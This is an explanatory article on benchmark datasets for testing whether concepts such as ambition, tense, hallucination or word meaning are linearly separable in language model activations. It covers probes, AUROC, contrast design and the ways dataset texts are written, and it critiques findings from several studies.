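# Benchmark datasets for measuring concept separability in language model activations

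## What it means for activations to separate a concept

When a language model processes a text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Texts that share a property often produce activations on the same side of some boundary. A benchmark for concept separability measures how far this holds for one property at a time, such as ambition in a speaker or the past tense in a verb. It supplies texts with and without the property, prescribes how to turn each text into a single vector, and reports how separable the two groups of vectors are. Anyone who wants to monitor a model through its activations, or change its behaviour by editing them, needs this measurement to know whether the activations distinguish the property.

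### From a sentence to a score

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward update works on each token's vector separately. Each layer only adds to what it receives, so each token has one running vector through the whole model, called the residual stream. In most work on separability, an activation is the value of this stream for one token at one layer. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores set the probabilities for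 the next token. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a sentence of 20 tokens yields 660 vectors, including the 20 that enter the first layer.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built a dataset for the concept of ambition that shows the whole route. They took sentences from old books as templates and prompted GPT-4o to write two new sentences on each, one with ambition and one without. In one template a Miss Anstice wants some girls to understand something. The positive written on it, the text labelled as showing the concept, is:

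"I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently.

The negative is:

"I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty.

The two sentences differ in ambition, but the speakers also have different names, and only Jake mentions a number. These differences can't be separated from the concept using one pair, so the method relies on them cancelling out over thousands of pairs.

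Each sentence goes through the model separately. At a chosen layer, the experimenter keeps either the last token's vector, which contains information from earlier tokens through attention, or the average of all the token vectors. Either way, each sentence becomes one vector of 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained on these vectors while the model itself stays frozen. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the sum is 2 for Jake's sentence and −1 for Sarah's. The outputs are then 0.88 and 0.27, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies both correctly. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained on 70 per cent of their 11,854 ambition examples and tested on a separate 20 per cent.

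The weights of a linear probe form a vector that points in some direction in activation space, called a concept direction. A text's score depends only on how far its activation lies along that direction. Subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one gives another concept direction, the difference of means, which requires no training. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines positives and negatives as linearly separable if there are weights *w* and an offset *b* such that *w*·*h* + *b* is above zero for the activation *h* of every positive, and zero or below for every negative. The boundary between the two sides is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat sheet in a space of many dimensions.

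On held-out texts the two groups usually overlap somewhat, and a benchmark then has to report a degree of separation. A common choice is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative. For four texts one can count it by hand. Add to the two sentences above a second positive with a score of 0.45 and a second negative with a score of 0.60, and compare every positive with every negative:

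| | Negative, 0.27 | Negative, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, 0.88 | positive higher | positive higher |
| Positive, 0.45 | positive higher | negative higher |

The positive text scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75 (a tie would count as half). Accuracy with the cut at 0.5 is 50 per cent, because the scores of 0.45 and 0.60 fall on the wrong side. Moving the cut to 0.35 raises accuracy to 75 per cent but does not change the AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, while an AUROC of 1 means that some cut divides the tested texts without error.

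### The parts of a benchmark

The ambition dataset and the experiment around it contain everything that a separability benchmark has to fix:

| Part | What it settles | In the ambition benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Concept definition | Which texts count as showing the concept | A written description of its features |
| Positives | The texts that show it | Generated sentences with ambition present |
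| Negatives | What the concept stands in contrast to | Sentences on the same templates, ambition absent |
| Extraction rule | Which layer and which tokens supply the vector | Every layer; last token or average |
| Probe | How a vector becomes a score | Linear classifier, one weight per dimension |
| Score | How to summarise the separation | Accuracy on held-out examples |
| Controls | What the same procedure yields when there is nothing to find | Randomised labels or inputs, which brought accuracy down to about 50 per cent |

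A change in any of these can change the result while the model stays the same. Lee and colleagues cite an example from Nanda and colleagues (2023), who studied a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when distinguishing black stones from white ones, and 99 per cent when distinguishing the current player's stones from the opponent's. The activations contained the board information in both cases, but the first definition of the concept did not match how the model represented it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, location in the model, feature and dataset. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, had already described probe performance as depending on the probe, the model and the datasets used for both.

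### Origins

Belinkov dates the first studies of this kind to 2015, when Köhn, and Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Over the next three years, several groups did the same with vectors for whole sentences, for example to test whether they encoded the tense of the main verb. Alain and Bengio proposed probes for vision models in the same period. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to any concept for which a user can collect examples. For the concept of stripes, the user gathers pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures. About 30 pictures of a concept were enough in some of the paper's experiments. A linear classifier separates the activations of the two sets, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary is the "concept activation vector". Kim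 and colleagues then computed whether a small step along this vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". Since even a random set of pictures produces some vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and accepted a concept only if its effect was consistent.

### Three claims that rest on the same score

Separating a concept in the activations did not show that it affected the model's output, so Kim and colleagues needed a separate test for that effect. Much early probing work was less careful. Belinkov found that authors took good probe performance as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of information, often without defining these terms. Researchers need to distinguish at least three claims: that the information can be decoded from the activations, that it lies along one direction that generalizes to other texts, and that the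 model uses it.

Decodability is the weakest of these claims, and a good score on held-out texts is enough to support it if the score is well above those of the controls. It can be a modest finding. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the token embeddings of each sentence, taken before the first layer, and a probe on these averages detected ambition with 87 per cent accuracy. The averages contain no information about word order or context. Word choice alone is therefore enough to produce most of the separation in that dataset, and a score of about 90 per cent from a deeper layer should be compared with that 87 per cent.

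A direction that generalises has to work on texts that differ from the training texts in topic, format or source. An ordinary test split cannot show this, because it shares the incidental features of the training data. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that the same model with the same prompt wrote all their examples, so the test accuracy may overstate how well the probe works on other texts. They also ran the probes, without retraining, over 50 stories of 32 sentences in which only two linking sentences showed the concept. The average output of the last-token probe rose above 0.5 at those sentences and fell below it elsewhere. This is evidence of transfer to longer contexts, though a prompted language model wrote the stories too. Older work on word vectors shows how badly transfer can fail. Lee and colleagues recall that adding and subtracting vectors from GloVe, a widely used set of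 word vectors, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test but under 30 per cent in a larger one.

Whether the model uses the information depends on what happens after the layer being probed, so testing this requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can recover information that is of no use to the task. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one of these encoders with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent when the same encoder was trained on an equal amount of data with mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. On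 the ordinary task, replacing them with random vectors cut the probe's accuracy for that encoder from about 82 to 61 per cent. The experiment proves that encoders can retain information their task does not need, but it does not show how common this is today. The encoders predate transformers, the architecture of current language models, and their task was narrow, whereas a model that predicts the next word of arbitrary text has some use for almost any property of the text.

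Newer results support this. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested 50 concepts by steering, which means adding a concept direction to the activations while the model generates text. Probes restricted to the directions with the largest downstream effect steered much better than ordinary probes and detected the concepts almost as well, so ordinary probes must have relied partly on directions that have little effect on the output. *Line of Sight* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, also uses steering to test whether a model uses a feature, because linear probes often find features with no causal role.

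Two measures of separability can disagree about the same activations. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) trained probes and computed manifold capacity on a model's activations as it worked through nested true-or-false expressions step by step. Manifold capacity is high when the two classes remain separable even after the activations are projected onto only a few random dimensions. For each intermediate result, capacity peaked just before the model wrote the answer down, fell, and rose again when a later step needed the result. Probe accuracy stayed high long after the first peak. They interpret this to mean that information can remain retrievable when it is no longer arranged for processing. The timing fits that interpretation well, but a correlation in time is weaker evidence that the model uses the information than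 an intervention would be.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes are the usual tool because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularized this wording in 2022. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all features are linear, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples refute the strong version, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because its defender can always reply that the counterexample is not one of the linear features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis a family of hypotheses.

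Park and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Lee and colleagues, studied pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". They asked whether all the differences lie in a shared subspace, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it. They proved that these three properties are equivalent under a suitable way of measuring angles and lengths. The proof covers only the last layer, so it does not justify a benchmark that probes a middle layer, such as layer 15. Most experiments find the clearest separation in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem.

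A linear probe can perform poorly on a feature even if the model stores that feature linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear storage and linear readout as separate assumptions, and proves a gap between what linear and non-linear decoders can recover from linearly stored features.

The main qualification is that some features need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be a reducible pair, since each can vary without the other. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the seven days of the week arranged in order around a circle, which is irreducible because a position on a circle takes two coordinates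 that depend on each other.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether the models use the circle. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole layer did. They found few such features that they could interpret and could not say why, so it is unclear how many exist. They also accept that the circle is linear in a looser sense, because it lies in a flat plane.

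If a model represents the days of the week as seven points on a circle, a benchmark's separability score depends on how the days are grouped. A straight line can cut off any single day, so texts about Wednesday could separate almost perfectly from texts about the other days, and nobody could tell from the score that the days lie on a circle. But no straight line in that plane can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, even though the model's representation of the days is the same.

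## Choosing the contrast, and the benchmarks that already supply it

Whether the days of the week are separable depends on how a benchmark groups them, and the same is true of any other concept. A probe learns whatever distinguishes its positive training examples from its negative ones, so changing the negatives changes the classification task, even if the positives, the model and the layer stay the same. To say whether ambition is separable in a model, we must first specify what it should be separable from. The score would be different if the negatives were sentences about lazy people rather than sentences unrelated to ambition.

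Experiments on word meaning show how much the choice of contrast matters. *CALE* (Liétard and Loiseau, 2025) takes its texts from SemCor, a corpus whose annotators linked words to their meanings in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. *CALE* pairs occurrences of words and labels a pair positive if both words express the same concept. A sentence about a boy who can "distinguish" note values and one about a patient who can "recognize" shapes form a positive pair, because both verbs mean telling things apart. The sentence about the patient forms a negative pair with one about a government that refuses to "recognize" a people's autonomy, because there the same verb means to acknowledge.

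To classify a pair, they computed the cosine distance between the two vectors, which depends only on the angle between them, and called the pair positive if the distance fell below a threshold. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative pairs, where guessing gives 50 per cent. With XLM-R, a multilingual model, vectors averaged over layers 14 to 17 scored 68.4 per cent on pairs of different words and 59.1 per cent on pairs that repeat one word. In the first four layers the order reversed, with scores of 50.0 and 54.2 per cent. Further training on such pairs raised the scores to 86.4 and 65.9 per cent, widening the gap.

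Liétard and Loiseau also tried a rule that ignores the sentences and labels a pair positive whenever the word is the same. It scored 65.1 per cent on all pairs together, not far below the 70.9 per cent of XLM-R's middle layers. On same-word pairs alone, or different-word pairs alone, the rule can only score 50 per cent. Anyone who wants to measure meaning should therefore hold the word constant, or at least report the same-word pairs separately.

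### Present against absent

Most benchmarks contrast texts that show the concept with texts that do not, as the ambition dataset does. A high score then means that activations differ between the positives and the particular negatives chosen. Matched pairs, such as the ambition sentences written on one template, keep topic and structure roughly equal. Independent negatives, collected separately from the positives, are easier to collect and more varied, but they also differ from the positives in source. If the positives were lines of dialogue and the negatives were encyclopaedia sentences, a probe could score well by detecting dialogue.

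Even with a familiar concept, builders draw the line between presence and absence in different places. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, tested detectors on seven benchmarks, several of which concern hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts. The table gives the best accuracy that any activation-based method reached on each hallucination task, using Llama-3.1-8B:

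| Task | Contrast | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | Answers with and without a hallucination | 93.8% |
| HaluEval, general | The same contrast on general texts, using directions learned from the question-answering part | 84.6% |
| FAVA | Texts with at least one hallucination, and texts with none | 68.4% |
| HaluEval-Wild | Six kinds of user query that tend to cause hallucinations | 70.2% |

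Hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B looks almost perfectly separable in the first row but hard to detect in the third. The rows differ in their texts and amount of training data as well as in the contrast. The last task is also a different kind of task, because its labels sort questions before the model has hallucinated anything.

Choosing a contrast also means choosing the proportion of positives. On the general HaluEval task, an earlier detector, LLM-Check, had an accuracy of 67.3 per cent and an F1 score of 0.025. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are truly positive with the share of positives that are flagged, and it approaches zero when the detector finds almost no positives. LLM-Check must have reached its accuracy by labelling nearly every text negative, which gives high accuracy when most texts are negative. If a benchmark is meant to estimate how well a monitor will work in use,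 its builder should set the share of positives close to the share expected there, or report a score that does not depend on it.

### Opposites and degrees

Some researchers contrast a concept with its opposite. Ma and Wolfinger describe a common form of steering that assumes a single direction from a concept such as deception to a counterpart such as honesty. A benchmark of opposites compares the two extremes, so it tends to produce high scores and provides no information about the texts in between.

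Suppose that, along some direction, sentences about lazy speakers average −3, neutral sentences average 0, and sentences about ambitious speakers average 3, and that each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A probe trained on ambitious against lazy speakers puts its boundary at 0 and reaches an AUROC of almost 1, but it would be useless as a detector of ambition because half of all neutral sentences fall on the ambitious side. A probe trained on ambitious against neutral sentences has a lower AUROC, about 0.98, but is a better detector because its boundary lies at 1.5 and only 7 per cent of neutral sentences cross it.

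Opposites work well when the question is about the axis itself, such as whether one direction orders texts from pessimistic to optimistic. The builder should still add neutral texts to the test set and check that they land in the middle. If the concept comes in degrees, numerical labels keep information that two extreme classes leave out. Beaglehole and colleagues extended their method to such labels and used it to steer attributes like the rating in a product review.

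### Values of an attribute

Every finite English verb has a tense, so a tense benchmark has no "absent" class. It contrasts past with present, and a high score means the activations distinguish two values of an attribute that every text has. This makes it easier to match the texts in the two classes, since a small change of wording can often switch a sentence from one value to the other. SentEval, a widely used early toolkit for evaluating sentence vectors, includes probing tasks of this kind, such as the tense of the main verb. RAVEL applies the same idea to facts about named entities, such as the country a city is in.

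When a concept has ordered values, such as years, the spacing between them affects the score. A probe that separates texts about 1492 from texts about 2020 could rely on topics such as ships and viruses. Texts about 1914 and 1918 share the topic of the First World War, so separating them takes finer information about dates. A report of a score for "year" should therefore list the years used, and preferably give separate results for years that are close together and far apart.

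### Sibling categories

A benchmark can directly contrast sibling concepts, such as animals and plants, which are both kinds of living thing. A high score shows that the model distinguishes the two. It doesn't show that a probe could pick out animals in general, because the contrast didn't include examples such as furniture or weather.

Ma and Wolfinger built a small test of this kind from WordNet, which also arranges its entries in a hierarchy. They collected every word below an entry such as "animal", then dropped words with a different main meaning, such as "schoolmaster", which is the name of a food fish but usually means a teacher. They kept only words that form a single token in the model's vocabulary, since their method assigns one vector to each token. For Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, this left 93 animal words, 48 plant words, 498 cognition words and 1,302 event words.

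In each run they drew equal numbers of words from two categories, for example 40 animal words and 40 plant words. They trained a linear probe on 60 per cent of the words, tested it on the rest, and averaged the error over 500 runs. They repeated this for three representations of a word. The output vector is the word's entry in the model's final matrix, after a rescaling called whitening. The final hidden vector comes from the model's last layer. The region representation, their own proposal, derives from the set of final activations for which the model would choose that word as the next token.

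| Model | Animal–plant: output vector | Hidden vector | Region | Event–cognition: output vector | Hidden vector | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.111 | 0.213 | 0.192 | 0.180 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.087 | 0.148 | 0.108 | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.206 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.167 | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.193 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.101 | 0.120 | 0.128 | 0.237 | 0.242 | 0.198 |

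When they mixed the words of the two categories at random, the error rose to about 0.5 in every case, so the probe was not just finding a boundary that any two lists of words would have.

In these figures, the choice of contrast affected error more consistently than the choice of representation. Error was higher for events and cognition than for animals and plants in all four models and with all three representations. Ma and Wolfinger conclude that defining concepts as regions improves separability. The region representation did have the lowest error for events and cognition in every model, but for animals and plants it had the lowest error only in Phi-2, and the output vector was better in the other three. A test on a single pair of categories could therefore have supported or contradicted their conclusion, depending on the pair.

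The animal–plant differences are also small for a test of this size. The test set contains 32 of the 80 words, so one mistake changes the error by about 0.03, and the errors of single runs on Phi-2 had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06. Averaging over 500 runs removes most of this noise, but each run uses 40 of the same 48 plant words, so the averages are much less precise for plants in general than for these word lists.

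The error may be higher for abstract categories because the model represents events and cognition as closer together. The labels may also be less clean, because many abstract words have several meanings that share a single vector. Ma and Wolfinger acknowledge this problem even for concrete words, since the token for "dog" can also begin "dogma". Two of their three representations come from the final matrix, which is the same whatever text the model is reading. The test therefore measures how the vocabulary is organised, and a benchmark for running text has to use sentences.

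### Near and distant categories

In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) tested the expectation that distant categories separate better than near ones. They used three pairs of categories, chosen to be progressively harder for people to tell apart. They took 100 sentences per category and averaged the final-layer activations of each sentence. They measured separation without training a probe, by dividing the average distance between sentences of different categories by the average distance between sentences of the same category. A ratio of 1 means no separation on this measure. The models were GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and BERT-large, an older encoder.

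| Pair | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hate speech and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Ponde and colleagues interpret these ratios as showing that separation declines as concepts become harder to distinguish. The two academic pairs give this interpretation little support, because their ratios are close together and, in BERT, the two branches of computer science are slightly further apart than computer science and Shakespeare. The remaining evidence is the drop for hate speech, which is large and appears in both models.

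That drop could also come from differences in how the texts were sourced. The Shakespeare examples are famous lines such as "Brevity is the soul of wit", while the computer science examples are modern textbook definitions, so the two sets differ in century, style and sentence type as well as subject. Ponde and colleagues took the hate-speech pair from a single collection of tweets about the 2020 US presidential election, so that differences of platform and style would not be mistaken for differences of concept. But they matched sources only for this pair, which also has the least clearly defined concept, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the matched sources and how much from the unclear definition.

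Another experiment in the same paper suggests that source can matter a lot. Ponde and colleagues used two image classifiers to compare photographs of roads in India and Turkey with the typical activation pattern for Indian roads. Although all the photographs show roads, the Turkish ones consistently deviated more from that pattern than new Indian ones did. To isolate the effect of distance between categories, the near and distant pairs would have to come from one source, for example encyclopaedia entries of similar length.

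A ratio close to 1 also doesn't mean that a probe would fail, because the ratio depends on every dimension of the activation, whereas a probe can rely on a single direction. Suppose activations have 2,880 dimensions, as in GPT-OSS-20B, and that within each category these vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the two categories' means differ by 6 in only one dimension. The average squared distance is then 5,760 within a category and 5,796 between categories, so the ratio of typical distances is about 1.003. Yet a cut halfway between the two means in that dimension classifies 99.9 per cent of the texts correctly. Real activations are more complicated, but a ratio of 1.012 is clearly compatible with a useful probe.

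Ponde and colleagues looked for further structure by comparing how the activations of each category spread around their average, using a measure that is zero when the two spreads are identical. This measure was about 1.2 or more for the academic pairs, but only 0.416 for hate speech in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.492 in BERT. Randomly relabelling the tweets produced a difference as large as the observed one in 2.5 per cent of cases for GPT-OSS-20B and 13 per cent for BERT, so only the GPT-OSS-20B result is even marginal evidence of a difference. Prefixing each tweet with an instruction to classify it did not help. They conclude that the models may not encode a clear distinction for this concept, but accept that a classifier could still learn one. Training a linear probe on the same tweets would test this directly.

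### True against false

In a benchmark of true and false statements, positives and negatives can have the same topic and almost the same words. For example, replacing "Egypt" with "Peru" in a true sentence about the location of the Great Pyramid makes it false. This contrast interests researchers who want to detect errors or dishonesty because the label depends on whether the sentence matches the facts.

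A probe could score well by detecting how common a combination of words is rather than whether the statement is true. For example, "Egypt" appears near "pyramid" far more often than "Peru" does. To separate truth from familiarity, a benchmark needs true statements that sound odd and false statements that sound natural.

A low score is also ambiguous, because a model can't separate true from false statements about facts it doesn't know. Beaglehole and colleagues used TruthGen, a truthfulness benchmark, as one of their seven benchmarks. Their detector did better than GPT-4o prompted to judge the same statements when they used the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, but not when they used the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The larger model may represent truth more clearly, or it may know more of the facts. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by asking the model about each fact directly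 and reporting separability only on the facts it gets right.

### Many classes at once

Accuracy has to be judged against the number of classes, because guessing is usually less accurate when there are more of them. The 70.2 per cent on HaluEval-Wild is for six classes, where guessing would give about 17 per cent if the classes were equally frequent. A probe can also score well overall without ever telling two of the six classes apart, if the other four are easy, so a multi-class benchmark should report results for each pair as well as the total.

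*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for concepts with many values. It covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. The first four are hierarchical and have no natural order. Animals, for instance, divide into six categories such as mammals and birds, each with five members. For each member, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending in its name, such as one that identifies Egypt as the country containing the Great Pyramid of Giza. The researchers removed the final word and recorded the activation at the token just before it, so the model has to infer the animal or country from the rest of the sentence.

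They also checked whether the models could do so. The right word was among the model's five most likely continuations for 67 to 100 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model and the concept. The lowest figure was for plants in Gemma-3-1B, the smallest of the four models, so a third of the activations for that combination may not contain the information they are labelled with.

The labels in this dataset allow several contrasts on the same texts. One could compare animals with everything else, mammals with birds, or lions with horses, and see how the score changes while the source and style of the sentences stay fixed. Half of the published splits hold out an entire category, such as all the birds, which tests whether a representation of "animal" extends to kinds of animal that were not in the training data.

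Appapogu and colleagues, however, evaluated each method by the text it led the model to produce, not by training probes to score separability. They used the method to find a representation of the concept, drew points from it, and inserted these into the model's activations. Another language model then rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it was fluent and whether it followed the original instruction. These three ratings follow AxBench, an earlier benchmark for steering. The team added a fourth rating for diversity, which is low if a supposed representation of animals produces only dogs. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four ratings, which drops sharply if any one of them is low.

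For Gemma-3-1B, the ordinary difference of means between texts with and without the concept scored 1.04. A version built from the differences between classes within a concept scored 1.59, and four other methods that use several dimensions scored between 1.54 and 1.58. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contrasting sibling classes instead of presence and absence, because the methods also have different starting points. Those with several dimensions draw points around the concept's average activation, while the single directions have no such centre. Points scattered at random around that average, without any learned directions, scored 1.39. Appapogu and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to the centre, although random scattering did much worse in the other three models, where the directions must matter more.

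For the days of the week, they also fitted a closed curve through the average activations of the seven days. In Gemma-3-27B, points on this curve scored 1.93, compared with 1.33 for the difference of means and 1.87 for instructing the model to mention the concept. In Llama-3.1-8B, the curve scored 1.71 and the instruction 1.86. The curve results agree with the circle that Engels and colleagues found, but they don't measure how accurately a probe could read the day from the activations.

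### Large collections

A conclusion from one contrast may not hold for another, as the WordNet results showed. Researchers who compare probes or models therefore use collections of many datasets.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled such a collection in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* to compare ordinary probes with probes on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network that converts an activation into a longer vector whose entries, called latents, are mostly inactive at any one time. Latents often correspond to something recognisable, so a probe that uses only a few of them could be easier to interpret and less likely to pick up noise. Their SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents. In the standard setting, they trained probes on 1,024 examples per dataset, half positive and half negative, at the layer where ordinary probes worked best, and averaged the AUROC over all the datasets.

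Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered average performance in this setting. Kantamneni and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because the structure an SAE supplies adds little when an ordinary probe has plenty of balanced data, and they went on to test harder conditions. An SAE probe could still be the better choice for a particular concept despite the lower average, so someone interested in one concept should check the results on individual datasets that resemble it.

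The seven benchmarks of Beaglehole and colleagues are a smaller collection for monitoring hallucination, toxicity, harmful requests and untruthful statements. Their method, the recursive feature machine, trains a non-linear predictor on the activations, finds the directions that most affect its output, and retrains it with more weight on those directions. At a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, whether it beat logistic regression depended on the benchmark. Logistic regression was slightly better on HaluEval's question-answering task (92.8 per cent against 91.6), but the recursive feature machine was better on the general HaluEval task (82.0 per cent against 71.0) and on FAVA (63.9 against 57.8). MIT News reported in February 2026 that a study by the same four researchers had appeared in *Science*. One of them, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, said its message was that language models contain concepts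 they do not actively expose, and that the method can extract and activate these.

Holmes collects probing datasets for linguistic properties in areas such as syntax and meaning. SAEBench, a suite for evaluating SAEs, includes probing tasks that limit the probe to a few latents. Both are better for comparing models or SAEs than for testing whether a new concept is separable, which usually requires new texts.

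### Existing benchmarks compared

Before reusing any of these datasets, it is worth checking that its contrast matches the intended claim. The table lists the datasets described above and the ambition dataset.

| Benchmark | Contrast | Text source | Size | Score | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition dataset of Abdelwahab and colleagues | Present against absent, in matched pairs | GPT-4o, using sentences from old books as templates | 11,854 examples | Probe accuracy | Detecting a trait in short sentences |
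| Word-meaning pairs of Liétard and Loiseau | Same or different concept, with the same or different words | SemCor | About 220,000 pairs | Balanced accuracy of a distance threshold | Separating meaning from word identity |
| WordNet test of Ma and Wolfinger | Sibling categories | Single words without context | 48 to 1,302 words per category for Phi-2 | Probe error | Studying how a vocabulary is organised |
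| Category pairs of Ponde and colleagues | Near and distant categories; hate speech against other tweets | Wikipedia, academic texts, other public sources and tweets | 100 sentences per category | Ratio of distances; difference in spread | A first look, before training a probe |
| Detection tasks of Beaglehole and colleagues | Present against absent; true against false; six kinds of query | Existing benchmarks of prompts and responses | Seven benchmarks | Accuracy and F1 | Testing monitors for hallucination or harmful content |
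| Collection of Kantamneni and colleagues | Two classes per dataset | Many separate datasets | 1,024 training examples per dataset in the standard setting | Average AUROC | Comparing kinds of probe |
| MAXBENCH, by Appapogu and colleagues | Many values of one concept, some in a hierarchy | Sentences by GPT-5, without their last word | Six concepts; 100 sentences per member in the hierarchical ones | Ratings of steered text | Comparing representations of concepts with many values |

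## Writing, labelling and checking the texts

If no existing benchmark has the right contrast, a builder has to find or write texts for both classes. The four common methods are reusing labelled corpora, filling templates, rewriting passages to remove the concept, and having a language model write both classes. Each method keeps some properties of the texts equal between the classes but lets others vary with the label.

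### Reusing labelled corpora

Existing corpora offer natural text that is already labelled. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) uses 37,693 passages from 20 public datasets to cover 17 concepts, such as academic tone and toxicity. For ten of these concepts, the negatives are independent samples from other sources. The benchmark has equal numbers of positives and negatives, and for 15 concepts every passage is between 300 and 500 tokens long. The passages for each concept come from at least three subject areas, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising one field's vocabulary. Positives and negatives can still differ in topic, author and style.

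A dataset that reuses a corpus also inherits its labelling mistakes. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes an experiment on SemCor, the corpus from which Liétard and Loiseau drew their word-meaning pairs. The experimenters relabelled SemCor with a frontier language model and retrained three standard systems for identifying word senses, changing only the labels. Such systems had scored between 79 and 83 per cent for a decade, and the retrained ones gained several points on test sets that had not been relabelled.

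### Filling templates

A template fixes most of a sentence and leaves slots for the words that carry the concept. The text outside the slots is the same in both classes, but the words in the slots can reveal the label. *Week 3*, a Northeastern University course guide to evaluating language models, illustrates politeness with the pair "Could you please pass the salt?" and "Pass the salt." A probe could separate thousands of such pairs by detecting "please". The guide lists length as one of the features that stay the same, but the polite version has twice as many words and is a question rather than a command.

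Templates work best when swapping a word or phrase is enough to change the concept. In *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (2026), for example, the two prompts in a pair differ only in the social group they mention. Writers can rarely express abstract concepts such as ambition by filling a slot in a template.

### Rewriting a passage to remove the concept

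For the other seven concepts in PoolBench, including hedging and causation, Agarwal made each negative from a positive by deleting or replacing the words that signal the concept. The two passages share a topic and a source document, and their lengths differ by at most 25 tokens. (Matching length is not always possible. One of the datasets on *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* contrasts 994 concise answers with verbose ones, so length is part of the concept.)

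Only the negatives are edited this way, so a probe could learn to detect the awkward phrasing where a word is missing. The concept may also survive the edit, as in "The road flooded and the bus came late", which still implies a cause without the word "because".

A language model can handle rewrites that are too complex for simple rules. The dataset in *SLAM* (2026), a study of hidden marks in generated text, has 46,579 sentence pairs covering 104 grammatical phenomena. For 14 of these phenomena, a model wrote pairs with the same meaning but different structure. A program then converted each sentence into a formal representation of its meaning and checked that the two matched. That check suits grammar, but not a concept like ambition, because removing ambition from a sentence changes its meaning.

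The choice between independent and rewritten negatives may affect the score a great deal. Sorting Agarwal's 17 concepts by AUROC and by type of negative gives this pattern:

| AUROC | Concepts with independent negatives | Concepts with rewritten negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 4 | 2 |
| Near chance | 0 | 5 |

Agarwal attributes the scores near chance to limits in how the models represent those concepts. The scores in the table could also reflect how the negatives were made. Changing a few words in a 400-token passage leaves two very similar texts, whereas passages from different sources differ in many ways that a probe can use. The concepts also differ, since Agarwal used rewriting for those that depend on a few specific words. Separating these explanations would require building both kinds of negative for the same concept.

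### Generating both classes

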